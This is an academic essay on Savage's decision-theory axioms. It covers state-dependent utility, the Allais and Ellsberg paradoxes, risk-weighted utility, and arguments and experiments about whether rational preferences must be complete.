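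Suppose that, in the grand world, a patient gives type 1 a probability of 60% and type 2 a probability of 40%. She expects chronic pain with probability 80% if she has type 1 and 20% if she has type 2, whatever the treatment. Pain halves the value of any length of life, and death has utility 0. If we describe outcomes only by length of life, each length is worth on average 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 of its pain-free value under type 1, and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 under type 2. A bet on type 1 then has weight 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and a bet on type 2 has weight 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. She is indifferent between them whatever lengths of life are at stake, so the small world yields a probability of 50% for type 1.

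If we add coin tosses to divide the states finely, she satisfies all seven axioms in the small world. We could recover 60% by including pain in the outcomes, but she would then have to rank acts that give her 20 painless years in states where she is in pain. Savage described misleading small worlds of this kind in his book. He thought people were unlikely to be misled by one, but admitted he had no practical test for recognising them.

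Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, points out that Savage's axioms require infinitely many states but permit as few as two outcomes, so they don't ensure that outcomes are described in enough detail. His own theorem allows an agent's descriptions of both states and outcomes to change. It gives conditions under which she maximises expected utility before and after the change, and the probabilities of events that remain in the new description keep their ratios. For instance, if a patient gives two types of illness probabilities of 60% and 40%, then learns that a third type exists and gives it 10%, the first two should fall to 54% and 36%. This rule limits how her probabilities change when she discovers new possibilities, but it doesn't determine which description reveals her real beliefs, because the theorem derives probabilities separately for each description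 and assumes state-independent utility in all of them.

### Whether a representation explains or justifies anything

The alternative descriptions so far have all used probabilities and expected utility. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that we can describe the same preferences without either. Suppose we describe the patient's confidence in an event by a number b equal to 9p + 1, where p is Savage's probability for it. Impossible events get 1 and certain events get 10. If type 1 has a probability of 60%, her confidence is 6.4 in type 1 and 4.6 in type 2. These add up to 11, but her confidence that she has one or the other is 10, because she is certain of it. Her confidence therefore violates the laws of probability. But if she weights each outcome's utility by b − 1 instead of b, she ranks all acts exactly as an expected-utility maximiser does, because each act's total is nine times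 its expected utility.

The function b seems to measure the same thing as probability on a different scale, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius both measure temperature. But then whether rational beliefs must add up like probabilities depends partly on the scale we choose, so the theorem alone doesn't show that they must. Zynda's alternative is also less radical in one way than state-dependent utility, because it preserves the ranking of events by likelihood. In the second description of the patient at the start, type 1 became more likely than type 2 instead of equally likely.

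Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that representation theorems can't be used to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are, or to justify the rules that degrees of belief should be probabilities and that people should maximise expected utility. One of their reasons is that real people violate the axioms, so the theorems don't apply to them. Edward Elliott has since weakened this objection with a representation theorem for agents whose beliefs needn't obey the laws of probability and who don't always maximise expected utility. His theorem doesn't solve the problem that several representations may fit the same agent.

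One reply to that problem draws on David Lewis, who held in 1974 that an interpretation of someone's beliefs and desires should fit her evidence as well as her behaviour. If the patient has read that two-thirds of people with her disease have type 1, and has no other relevant evidence, the description that gives type 1 a probability of 2/3 is the better one. I find no reason in Savage's axioms to ignore such evidence, but using it means preferences are no longer the only basis for attributing beliefs.

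Savage's proof also seems to reverse the order of explanation, since it derives probabilities and utilities from preferences. As Gaifman and Liu observe, the cook forms his preferences by considering how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much he would mind washing a saucer if he broke the egg into one first. He doesn't consult his preferences to find out how likely the egg is to be rotten. They add that if we could defend the axioms directly as requirements of rationality, the theorem would still give us a reason to use probabilities and utilities.

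Savage mainly used the axioms as a check on one's own decisions, which avoids much of this difficulty. A patient examining her own preferences can ask herself whether type 1 would dull her enjoyment of life, so she doesn't need to infer from her choices which description is true of her. An observer who sees only those choices can't tell which one is true.

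## The sure-thing principle and the Allais and Ellsberg choices

Savage's businessman, who would buy the property whichever party won, relies on the informal principle that one should choose an option that is better in every case. Pawitan and Lee point out that he compares only two acts, while P2 concerns four. P2 requires the agent to ignore any outcomes that two acts share, which is more controversial.

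### Better in every case

P2 implies the informal principle. Suppose the patient prefers the drug to standard care if she has type 1, and also if she has type 2. The drug gives A for type 1 and B for type 2, and standard care gives M for both. By P2, her preference given type 1 doesn't depend on what both treatments give for type 2, so we can let both give B. She therefore prefers "A or B" to "M or B". Similarly, if we let both treatments give M for type 1, she prefers "M or B" to "M or M". By transitivity, she prefers the drug to standard care.

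The informal principle does not imply P2. In Liu's version, where the preference given each type must hold whatever the shared outcomes are, the two steps above need only transitivity. Anyone with transitive preferences therefore satisfies this version, including the earlier patient who judged treatments by their worst outcomes and violated P2. On this reading, the businessman's reasoning can be sound without giving us a reason to accept P2.

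Even the informal principle is valid only when the choice doesn't affect the probability of the events, as Richard Jeffrey and later Judea Pearl pointed out. Suppose a patient would rather skip an unpleasant treatment if she is going to survive the year, and would also rather skip it if she is going to die. If the treatment improves her chance of survival, it doesn't follow that she should skip it. The principle can be applied to the patient's type, because no treatment changes it.

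### Allais's tickets

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais presented two choices that led many people to violate P2. Savage later restated them as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, each equally likely to win. The prizes are in dollars:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 |
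| 3 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because gamble 1 makes them rich for certain. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3 because gamble 4 offers a much larger prize with only a slightly smaller chance of winning. Together, these preferences violate P2. Gambles 1 and 2 both pay $500,000 on tickets 12 to 100, and if we change this shared prize to nothing, they become gambles 3 and 4. Under P2, anyone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 must therefore also prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4. The earlier patient who preferred plan 1 to plan 2 but plan 4 to plan 3 violated P2 in the same way, with M, H and D in place of the three prizes.

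No utility function fits these preferences. Let u(0) = 0. The preference for gamble 1 over gamble 2 requires

u(500,000) > 0.1u(2,500,000) + 0.89u(500,000),

which simplifies to 0.11u(500,000) > 0.1u(2,500,000). The preference for gamble 4 over gamble 3 requires exactly the reverse. Ordinary risk aversion therefore can't explain the pattern. A utility function that makes someone cautious enough to choose gamble 1 also makes her choose gamble 3.

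The Allais choices are compatible with P6, which only requires that *some* division of the states be fine enough to preserve the preference. Pawitan and Lee suggest that we could also see the pattern as a violation of P6, because changing gamble 1's prize to nothing on ticket 1 alone makes it worse than gamble 2. But ticket 1 has a 1% chance of being drawn, and the preference may survive the same change on a less likely event.

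### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described a similar problem about probabilities. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and each bet pays as follows:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
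| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know. This violates P2, because the two pairs of bets differ only in the outcome for yellow, which is the same for both bets within each pair.

No probability measure fits these preferences. The first requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). The contradiction doesn't depend on the utility of money, as long as $100 is better than nothing. The Allais choices, by contrast, conflict only with expected utility, not with the stated probabilities.

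A patient could face the same problem. Suppose a third of people with her disease have type 1, and the rest have type 2 or type 3 in unknown proportions. She might prefer a treatment that cures only type 1 to one that cures only type 2, but also prefer one that cures types 2 and 3 to one that cures types 1 and 3. Liu cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's view that the Allais choices involve indeterminate values and the Ellsberg choices involve indeterminate beliefs, which a set of probability measures might describe better than a single measure.

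### Savage's correction

Savage himself at first preferred gambles 1 and 4, but then used the ticket table to reconsider. Since tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both gambles in each pair, he thought both choices depended only on whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he kept his preference for gamble 1, switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

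Pawitan and Lee ask why Savage didn't change his preference between gambles 1 and 2 instead, since P2 requires only that the two choices agree. His reason was personal taste. Someone who would rather have the ten chances in eleven should choose gambles 2 and 4.

*The Noble Savage* (2010), a blog post by an economist, retells Savage's comparison with a man buying a car. The man is tempted to add a radio because it hardly changes the total price, then realises he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car. The comparison is apt if the ticket table merely makes the choice clearer. Allais's supporters can reply that the table draws attention away from an important fact, that only gamble 1 guarantees a prize.

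Someone might also keep both of Savage's reactions, preferring gamble 4 when she sees a list of probabilities and gamble 3 when she sees the table. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the dispute can shift to transitivity and the *reduction principle*, which says that only the probabilities of outcomes should matter. If this person accepts the reduction principle, she is indifferent between the two presentations of each gamble, so her preferences form a cycle and violate transitivity. To avoid the cycle, she has to let the presentation matter, which violates the reduction principle.

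### How common the violations are

According to *The Noble Savage*, over half of Allais's respondents showed his pattern, as did about a third of the blogger's students. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the pattern "fragile". It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top prize, and when experimenters list the probabilities directly instead of describing a lottery in stages. In some other designs, the reverse pattern of choosing gambles 2 and 3 is more common, and it also violates P2.

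Dislike of possibly receiving nothing may explain the Allais choices better than the attraction of certainty does. Stecher (2020) and two co-authors added a third choice, in which neither lottery guaranteed a particular prize but only one could pay nothing. Subjects who had made the Allais choices tended to avoid that lottery. The experimenters concluded that people dislike the possibility of receiving nothing, and found little evidence that they value certainty in itself. People with this dislike still violate P2, because how much they mind losing on ticket 1 depends on whether they could also lose on tickets 12 to 100.

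Allais also described the *common-ratio effect*, in which people prefer a sure prize to a larger one that is only likely, but reverse their preference when both probabilities shrink in the same proportion. This reversal violates independence. Some researchers argue that random errors in choice can produce what looks like this effect. When they ask subjects to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, they find no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the valuation tests are biased. Using a stricter test based on pairs of choices, they find that the common-ratio effect is still very common in existing data.

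### Whether people regard their violations as mistakes

Savage's experience suggests that people would correct their choices if they understood P2. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this with 29 subjects, who made hypothetical choices like Allais's. Subjects who had violated P2 then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. When the subjects chose again, violations were still the most common pattern.

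A later experiment repeated the test with 147 subjects and real money. Of the 60 subjects who initially violated P2, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. But of the 87 who initially obeyed it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading Allais's argument. The overall violation rate stayed at about 41%, but the violations became more systematic. Allais's pattern and its reverse were about equally common at first, whereas afterwards 50 subjects showed Allais's pattern and only 11 the reverse.

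Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the axioms before asking them to choose lotteries. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates, decided whether various rules should be used to make choices for them. Since those choices might determine their payment, they had a reason to accept only rules they agreed with. Most subjects (82%) accepted *branch independence*, the version of P2 for lotteries, while 15% accepted a control rule that required the opposite.

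The subjects then chose between lotteries. If their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they could change the choices, reject the rule or leave the conflict in place. There were 22 conflicts with branch independence. Subjects changed their choices in 55% of these, left the conflict in place in 41% and never simply rejected the rule. There were 96 conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Subjects changed their choices in 34% of these, rejected the axiom in 16% and left the conflict in place in 47%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of standard axioms are mistakes by the subjects' own standards.

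People might also change their choices simply because an experimenter has pointed out a conflict. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, therefore checked for each axiom whether subjects adjusted their choices to fit the axiom more often than to fit its opposite. They found a reliable difference for transitivity and for the rule that removing a rejected option shouldn't change a choice, but not for independence or branch independence. The branch independence result is weak evidence because so few conflicts arose, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's original method does find a difference. The evidence for independence is better, since subjects in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study of 500 people changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with the axiom and 31% of conflicts with its opposite.

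*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) modifies the same design to test four axioms, including branch independence. About a quarter of participants violated an axiom in a way that had a clear interpretation, and nearly 70% of these violations were intentional. Savage's account of his own error therefore seems true of some people, but a substantial number understand P2 and still violate it.

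The implications for P2 as a norm depend on one's view of axioms. *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014) argues that Savage and Allais never found common ground because Allais treated every axiom as a claim that observations could refute, while Savage did not. Allais also took sensible people's considered choices as evidence of what is rational. Someone who shares that view should take the experiments as evidence against P2. Others need a direct argument about whether the outcomes two acts share should affect the choice between them.

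### Whether shared outcomes should matter

The economist Paul Samuelson defended independence by comparing lotteries with ordinary goods. Butter can make bread more valuable because people eat them together. But a lottery's prizes never occur together, so he saw no reason why the value of one should depend on the others.

Allais and the philosophers Edward McClennen and Lara Buchak reject this argument. The agent chooses an act before she knows which state is true, so she may care about features of the whole act, such as its worst outcome or how widely its outcomes vary. Ticket 1 is the only ticket that pays nothing in gamble 2, but it is one of 90 such tickets in gamble 4. An agent who evaluates each ticket separately can't take this difference into account.

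Buchak's theory gives such concerns a precise form. We start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that improvement. Suppose the function squares the probability, and the three prizes have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1. The gambles then have these values:

| Gamble | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
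| 2 | 0.99² × 0.6 + 0.1² × 0.4 | 0.592 |
| 3 | 0.11² × 0.6 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.1² × 1 | 0.01 |

An agent with these values makes both of Allais's choices. Buchak argues that how much weight to give to the worse possibilities is up to the agent, just as her desires are.

Defenders of P2 reply that violating it can lose a person money. Suppose someone with Allais's preferences will learn whether the winning ticket is among tickets 1 to 11. If it is, both pairs of gambles leave her the same choice: $500,000 for certain or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Suppose she would then choose the $500,000. If she owns gamble 3, she will pay a small fee to exchange it for gamble 4. If the winning ticket turns out to be among the first eleven, she will pay again to change back. Otherwise both gambles pay nothing. Either way, she ends up with what gamble 3 would have paid, minus fees. If she would instead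 choose the ten chances in eleven, we can exploit her in the same way by starting with gamble 2 and offering her gamble 1.

McClennen answers that she should be *resolute*, which means choosing a plan and carrying it out. If she exchanged gamble 3 for gamble 4 because she preferred gamble 4 as a whole, she should keep it when she learns that the winning ticket is among the first eleven. She then pays only for an exchange she wanted and avoids the loss, but she must let tickets 12 to 100 influence her choice even though they can no longer win. Whether that is reasonable is close to the original question about P2, so the argument from costs doesn't settle the dispute.

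The decision theorist Howard Raiffa raised a similar objection to the Ellsberg choices. Suppose a person can have either of two packages:

- the bet on red if a fair coin lands heads, and the bet on "black or yellow" if it lands tails
- the bet on black if the coin lands heads, and the bet on "red or yellow" if it lands tails

She seems to prefer the first package however the coin lands. But for every colour of ball, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give her an even chance of $100. She can reply that she disliked two of the bets because their chances were unknown, and that combining them with a coin toss makes the chances known. So her preference between two bets on their own needn't carry over to packages that contain them. This reply is consistent, but it again requires her to judge each package as a whole.

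### Describing the outcomes more finely

Another reply is to keep P2 and change how the outcomes are described. Receiving nothing when 99 tickets in 100 would have won may be much more disappointing than receiving nothing when only ten would have won. If these are different outcomes, gambles 2 and 4 no longer give the same outcome on ticket 1, and the Allais choices don't violate P2.

The disappointment may have to be severe. Suppose the three prizes have utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1. Gamble 4 has expected utility 0.1 and gamble 3 has 0.088, so she prefers gamble 4. Without any disappointment, gamble 2 has expected utility 0.812, compared with 0.8 for gamble 1. For her to prefer gamble 1, losing in gamble 2 must have a utility below −1.2. It must then be worse than an ordinary loss by more than the difference in utility between nothing and $2,500,000. If the middle prize has a utility of 0.9,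 anything below −0.1 is enough.

Feelings also can't explain every case. The patient who chose plan 1 over plan 2 and plan 4 over plan 3 would not be disappointed if plan 2 killed her. To keep P2, we would have to treat "death when a safe treatment was available" as worse than ordinary death even though she would feel no difference. Buchak's theory, on which she can care about the risk itself, explains her choices more simply.

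Critics object that redescription makes P2 empty. If every difference between two acts can count as a difference between their outcomes, then no pair of choices can violate the axiom. John Broome proposed that we distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This keeps P2 from being empty, but a person must then decide on other grounds whether it is rational to care about a lost guarantee before she can tell whether the Allais choices violate P2.

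Redescribing the outcomes also brings back the problem of impossible constant acts, since no gamble could pay "nothing, when 99 tickets in 100 would have won" on every ticket.

### Models that weaken P2

P2 can be weakened without giving up completeness. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay, notes that agents who give up independence but keep von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms can still order their options and choose consistently. The main models differ in what they put in place of expected utility:

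- Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, weights outcomes according to their rank within an act and has the same mathematical form as Buchak's theory for known probabilities.
- Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, applies rank-dependent weights separately to gains and losses relative to a reference point.
- Weighted utility, which Chew Soo Hong developed, multiplies each probability by a weight that depends on the outcome and then rescales the results to add up to one.
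- Choquet expected utility, which David Schmeidler published in 1989, replaces the probability measure with one that needn't be additive, so "black or yellow" can count for more than black and yellow do separately.
- Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler published in the same year, judges each act by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability measures.

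## The completeness axiom: what it demands and whether people meet it

The models that weaken P2 still give every act a single value, so an agent who follows one can rank any two acts. P1 requires agents to be able to do this, and some theorists find that requirement harder to defend than P2.

### How much P1 asks

With six outcomes and two types of disease, there are 36 possible treatments and 630 pairs of them. P1 requires the patient, for every pair, to prefer one treatment or be indifferent between the two. If three coin tosses can also affect the result, there are 16 states and about 2.8 trillion treatments. Savage's theorem requires infinitely many states, and therefore infinitely many acts.

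These numbers alone don't make P1 unreasonable. Someone who scores each life by multiplying its length by its quality, and averages the scores, can rank trillions of treatments without thinking about them one by one. P1 is demanding for a patient who has no such formula, because she may be unable to rank even two real treatments.

P1 also applies to beliefs, since the patient must rank bets on any two events. For instance, she must decide whether she would rather stake a prize on having type 1 or on getting at least four heads in six tosses, even if nobody has studied how common type 1 is. Liu describes Savage's agents as "maximally opinionated" for this reason, and thinks a person who lacks good statistical information can rationally suspend judgement.

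Savage wrote that he knew of no decision principle that people accept more readily than the sure-thing principle, except possibly P1. He could offer only his own experience to someone who rejected his axioms as a matter of taste. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as when he caught himself in a contradiction, and at least one of the preferences disappeared.

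That experience supports transitivity but not completeness. A patient who can't rank A and B hasn't contradicted herself, so she has nothing to retract. Savage's guess that allowing such gaps would prove "a blind alley" was about how useful the resulting theory would be, so it gives no reason to think indecision is irrational.

Robert Aumann reached the opposite judgement in 1962, calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in Lederman, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, 2023). He thought that other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but that completeness is hard to accept even as a norm. His paper went on to develop expected utility without completeness. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already conceded, in a remark that Karni and Vierø quote, that it may be more realistic to allow for people who can neither state a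 preference between two options nor call them equally desirable.

### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument against completeness uses the test that distinguished incomparability from indifference at the start. A is 20 more years at 70% quality, A+ is 21 years at the same quality, and B is 15 years at 90%. The argument has five premises:

1. The patient does not strictly prefer A to B.
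2. She does not strictly prefer B to A.
3. She strictly prefers A+ to A.
4. She does not strictly prefer A+ to B.
5. Anyone who strictly prefers x to y, and is indifferent between y and z, strictly prefers x to z.

If she were indifferent between A and B, premises 3 and 5 would imply that she prefers A+ to B, which contradicts premise 4. So she isn't indifferent, and by premises 1 and 2 she prefers neither to the other. A and B are therefore incomparable for her, so her preferences violate P1.

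Premise 5 follows from transitivity, and few people would deny premise 3. Anyone who thinks the patient's preferences are complete must therefore reject premise 1, 2 or 4. If the patient ranks B above A, premise 2 is false, and if she ranks B below A, premise 1 is false. If she ranks them equally, she ranks A+ above B, so premise 4 is false. Anyone defending completeness must then explain why all three premises can seem true to the patient, even after careful thought.

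The defender can also accept the whole argument and reply that the patient ought to change her attitudes. The argument counts against P1 as a norm only if her attitudes are reasonable. Aumann's judgement suggests that they are, and the medical example makes this plausible, since nothing in her situation seems to require a precise exchange rate between years of life and their quality.

### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

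Perhaps the patient has a complete ranking but doesn't know what it is. Suppose that, by her own preferences, B is exactly as good as 20 years and 7 months at 70% quality. Then she prefers A+ to B and B to A, so premises 2 and 4 are false, but both differences are small enough for her to miss.

This explains her hesitation, but something must make the threshold 7 months rather than 5 or 9, and it is hard to say what if she has considered everything relevant and still isn't inclined either way. Savage would probably have had little use for such a threshold, because he considered a state of mind irrelevant to his theory if a person could reveal it only by talking.

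The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1997 that apparent incomparability is vagueness. He was writing about which of two things is better, but his argument can be adapted to preferences. Suppose the patient compares B with a series of lives at 70% quality, ranging from 10 years to 30, each one month longer than the last. She clearly prefers B to the shortest life and the longest life to B, but there seems to be no exact month at which her preference changes. On Broome's view, it is neither true nor false that she prefers the lives in the middle to B.

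His argument relies on a principle about vague comparisons. If it is false that B is better than some life, but not false that the life is better than B, then the life is better. Suppose the middle of the series contained lives definitely incomparable with B, and this region had a blurred upper edge. For a life in the blur, it would be false that B is better, but not quite false that the life is better. The principle would then make the life definitely better, so it couldn't be in the blur. Definite incomparability would therefore need a sharp edge, which Broome finds hard to believe. Erik Carlson replied in 2004 that the principle is dubious. Without it, a region of definite incomparability can have blurred edges.

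If Broome is right, P1 may be true of the patient in a limited sense. On one common account, a vague statement is true if it is true on every way of making its vague terms precise. Every precise version of her preferences ranks A and B, so it is true that she weakly prefers one to the other, although there is no fact about which. But each precise version has its own utility function, and her attitudes don't determine which one is hers. So Savage's conclusion that a *single* utility function describes her has little content.

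Ruth Chang accepts that neither life is better and that they aren't equally good, but denies that they are incomparable. One year at 70% quality is plainly worse than B, so the two are comparable. Lengthening that one-year life a month at a time eventually gives A. Chang holds that such a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so A and B must be comparable. She calls their relation *parity*, a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. Critics object that her reasoning resembles the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap.

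P1 still fails when two options are on a par, because the patient doesn't weakly prefer either to the other. The options are therefore incomparable in the sense defined at the start. Chang and other critics of completeness agree that the ranking has a gap but disagree about how to understand it.

Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl defend full comparability in *The Case for Comparability* (2023). They argue that if two things can each be compared with themselves in some respect, such as goodness, then one ranks at least as high as the other in that respect. They think we need this principle to explain why several ordinary patterns of inference are valid. They also find the usual arguments against it, including the small-improvement argument, less convincing than they seem.

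Their principle concerns words such as "better", whereas P1 concerns preferences. One treatment could be at least as good for the patient as another even if she has formed no preference between them. To derive P1, we would have to add that her preferences should always follow the facts about which option is better. Her preferences can't follow those facts if the facts are vague or if she has no way to discover them.

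### Whether choosing completes a preference

The patient must choose one treatment, the other, or neither, but her choice does not prove that her preferences are complete. To infer that she weakly prefers whatever she picks is to assume completeness already. Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that choices reveal preferences in this simple way if we assume that the preferences are complete.

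The economist Amartya Sen illustrates this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide between them. A sensible donkey would eat from either, since both are better than starving, but its choice wouldn't show that it found that haystack at least as good as the other. Sen distinguishes the *best* option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a *maximal* option, to which no alternative is preferred. If preferences are complete, every maximal option is also best. If A and B are incomparable, both are maximal and neither is best, so when the patient picks A, she shows only that she doesn't prefer B.

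Savage preferred evidence from behaviour to direct questions about what people think. But he thought it right for someone checking her own decisions to ask herself what she *would do*. The patient might answer that she would take the treatment that leads to A, because she has to take something, and still deny that A is at least as good as B.

Michael Mandler used this distinction to pose a dilemma for P1. The axiom requires one relation to be both complete and transitive, but each way of defining preference supports only one of these properties. Suppose the patient picks A over B on Monday and B over A+ on Tuesday, and would always pick A+ over A. If her preferences are her choices, they are complete but form a cycle, so they are not transitive. If her preferences are her judgements about which option is better for her, neither of her first two choices went against a preference. Her preferences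 are then plausibly transitive, but her having to choose gives no reason to expect them to be complete.

A defender of completeness can recommend that she treat Monday's choice as settling the matter and so pick A+ over B on Tuesday. This may be good advice, and money-pump arguments are meant to show that she could lose money by ignoring it. But she would then be creating a ranking as she chose, so we couldn't say her first choice had revealed one.

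### What forced choices leave open

Experimenters face the same problem as Mandler's patient. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed data from an experiment that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. In the experiment, 154 subjects divided many budgets among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three states. One state had a known probability of one-third, and the other two had unknown probabilities that summed to two-thirds. Only 20 subjects (13%) made choices perfectly consistent with maximising a well-behaved utility function, and none perfectly maximised expected utility with equal probabilities.

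Most of the inconsistencies were small. For at least two-thirds of subjects, shrinking every budget by a tenth would have removed all conflict with maximising some utility function. The data also don't test completeness alone, because subjects with complete preferences might make mistakes and those with incomplete preferences might happen to choose consistently. Allowing for incompleteness also makes such tests harder to run. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, by Ribeiro and Daniel Cajueiro (2025), finds that checking choices against an incomplete preference is computationally hard when researchers can't select the menus that people choose from.

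### Paying to postpone and letting chance decide

Several experiments therefore give people an alternative to choosing. In *Are preferences complete?* (2006), Danan and Ziegelmeyer asked subjects to compare lotteries with sure amounts of money and let them postpone a decision to a later session at a small cost. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay to postpone, because both options are equally good to them. Subjects did pay, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

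The experiment measured incompleteness as the width of the range of sure amounts that a person can't rank against a lottery, divided by the difference between the lottery's two prizes. If someone can't rank a lottery over $0 and $100 against any sure amount from $35 to $50, the measure is 0.15. But a person might also postpone the choice because she expects her tastes or circumstances to change, so the results show incompleteness only if we assume that people want flexibility because they can't yet compare the options.

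Cettolin and Riedl (2015) avoided this assumption in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*. Their subjects made 21 choices between two urns of 100 red and black balls, and could win €15 by drawing their chosen colour. Across the choices, the first urn's contents changed from all red to all black in steps of five balls, while the second urn always had the same unknown mixture. In each choice, subjects could also say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device picked the urn.

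A subject with an ordinary complete ranking should use this option at most once. If she is indifferent when the first urn gives her a 50% chance, she should prefer the first urn when that chance is 55% and the second urn when it is 45%. About half of the subjects used the option more than once. In another experiment, Cettolin and Riedl replaced the second urn with a sure payment, and hardly anyone used the option repeatedly. Simple error or a failure to notice small differences is therefore unlikely to explain the first result.

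But some people with complete preferences may like to let chance decide, for example because it reduces their exposure to the unknown urn. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, therefore tested whether subjects would pay to keep the random mixture. Someone who values the mixture should pay for it, while someone who used it to avoid a difficult comparison may refuse. Of the subjects who had shown the original pattern, about half behaved as incompleteness predicts, about a third behaved as a liking for randomisation predicts, and the rest behaved in a way that fitted both explanations. If these proportions are typical, incompleteness is the better explanation for about a quarter of people in this task, and at most about a third.

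### Asking people what they can't rank

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let 639 online participants say directly that they couldn't rank two gambles. Each gamble's payout depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could say they preferred one gamble, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know".

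To give participants a reason to answer honestly, Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each person's preferences from their answers and paid some participants according to what the estimate implied about gambles they hadn't seen. The estimate left out every comparison marked "don't know". A participant who was unsure could therefore avoid distorting the estimate by choosing that answer, while one who was indifferent could improve it by reporting indifference.

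39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 7% of their comparisons. One participant gave 17 such answers, the most of anyone. By this measure, a large minority of people violate completeness even for simple sums of money, though rarely.

Participants clearly distinguished "don't know" from "the same". When the two gambles were identical, 93% said they ranked them the same and less than 1% said they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti also gave 200 new participants gambles with some of the payoffs hidden. Here x and y stand for unknown amounts between $0 and $20, and each pair lists the payoffs for "not a verb" and "verb":

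| Comparison | Strict preference | The same | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ($14, x) and ($14, x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| ($14, x) and ($8, x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| ($14, x) and ($14, y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| Payoffs given by a complicated formula | 39–46% | 6–11% | 48–51% |

Hidden payoffs made people answer "don't know" only when the hidden amounts mattered to the comparison.

The answers don't look careless either. A participant who can't rank a gamble against the reference gamble shouldn't prefer the reference to a gamble that pays more than the first one in both states. When participants had a strict preference in such cases, it went in the expected direction 87% of the time, compared with 78% in the reverse test, which used gambles that paid less. The results were almost the same for gambles that participants ranked equal to the reference, so this check helps to rule out error but not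 indifference.

Uncertainty about the probabilities explained little. Of the participants who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported at least one gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave new participants an exact probability, 37% still reported a gap. People seem to struggle mainly with their attitudes to risk, much as the patient who can't weigh years against quality struggles with her values. Cettolin and Riedl, however, found almost no repeated use of the indifference option when probabilities were known. Their experiment varied only one probability at a time, whereas Nielsen and Rigotti's participants had to trade off payoffs in two states, which may be harder.

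### Reversals and hidden preferences

Participants in the same study also made all the comparisons without the "same" and "don't know" options. Their choices violated transitivity far more often when they had to choose, and the comparisons they had marked "same" or "don't know" accounted for about a third of the violations. Mandler's account predicts this pattern for people who have to pick between options they can't rank.

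95% of participants reported a strict preference at least once and then chose the other gamble when forced to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti call these reversals indirect evidence of incompleteness, and they found that reversals were most common in the comparisons that other people marked "don't know". But reversals are weak evidence on their own. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision again, and a person with complete preferences could do this by mistake. One way to discourage such mistakes is to charge for them. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) lets subjects select several items from a menu but charges them if they later want one they left out. Subjects can report complete indifference for free by selecting the whole menu, which gets them a random item.

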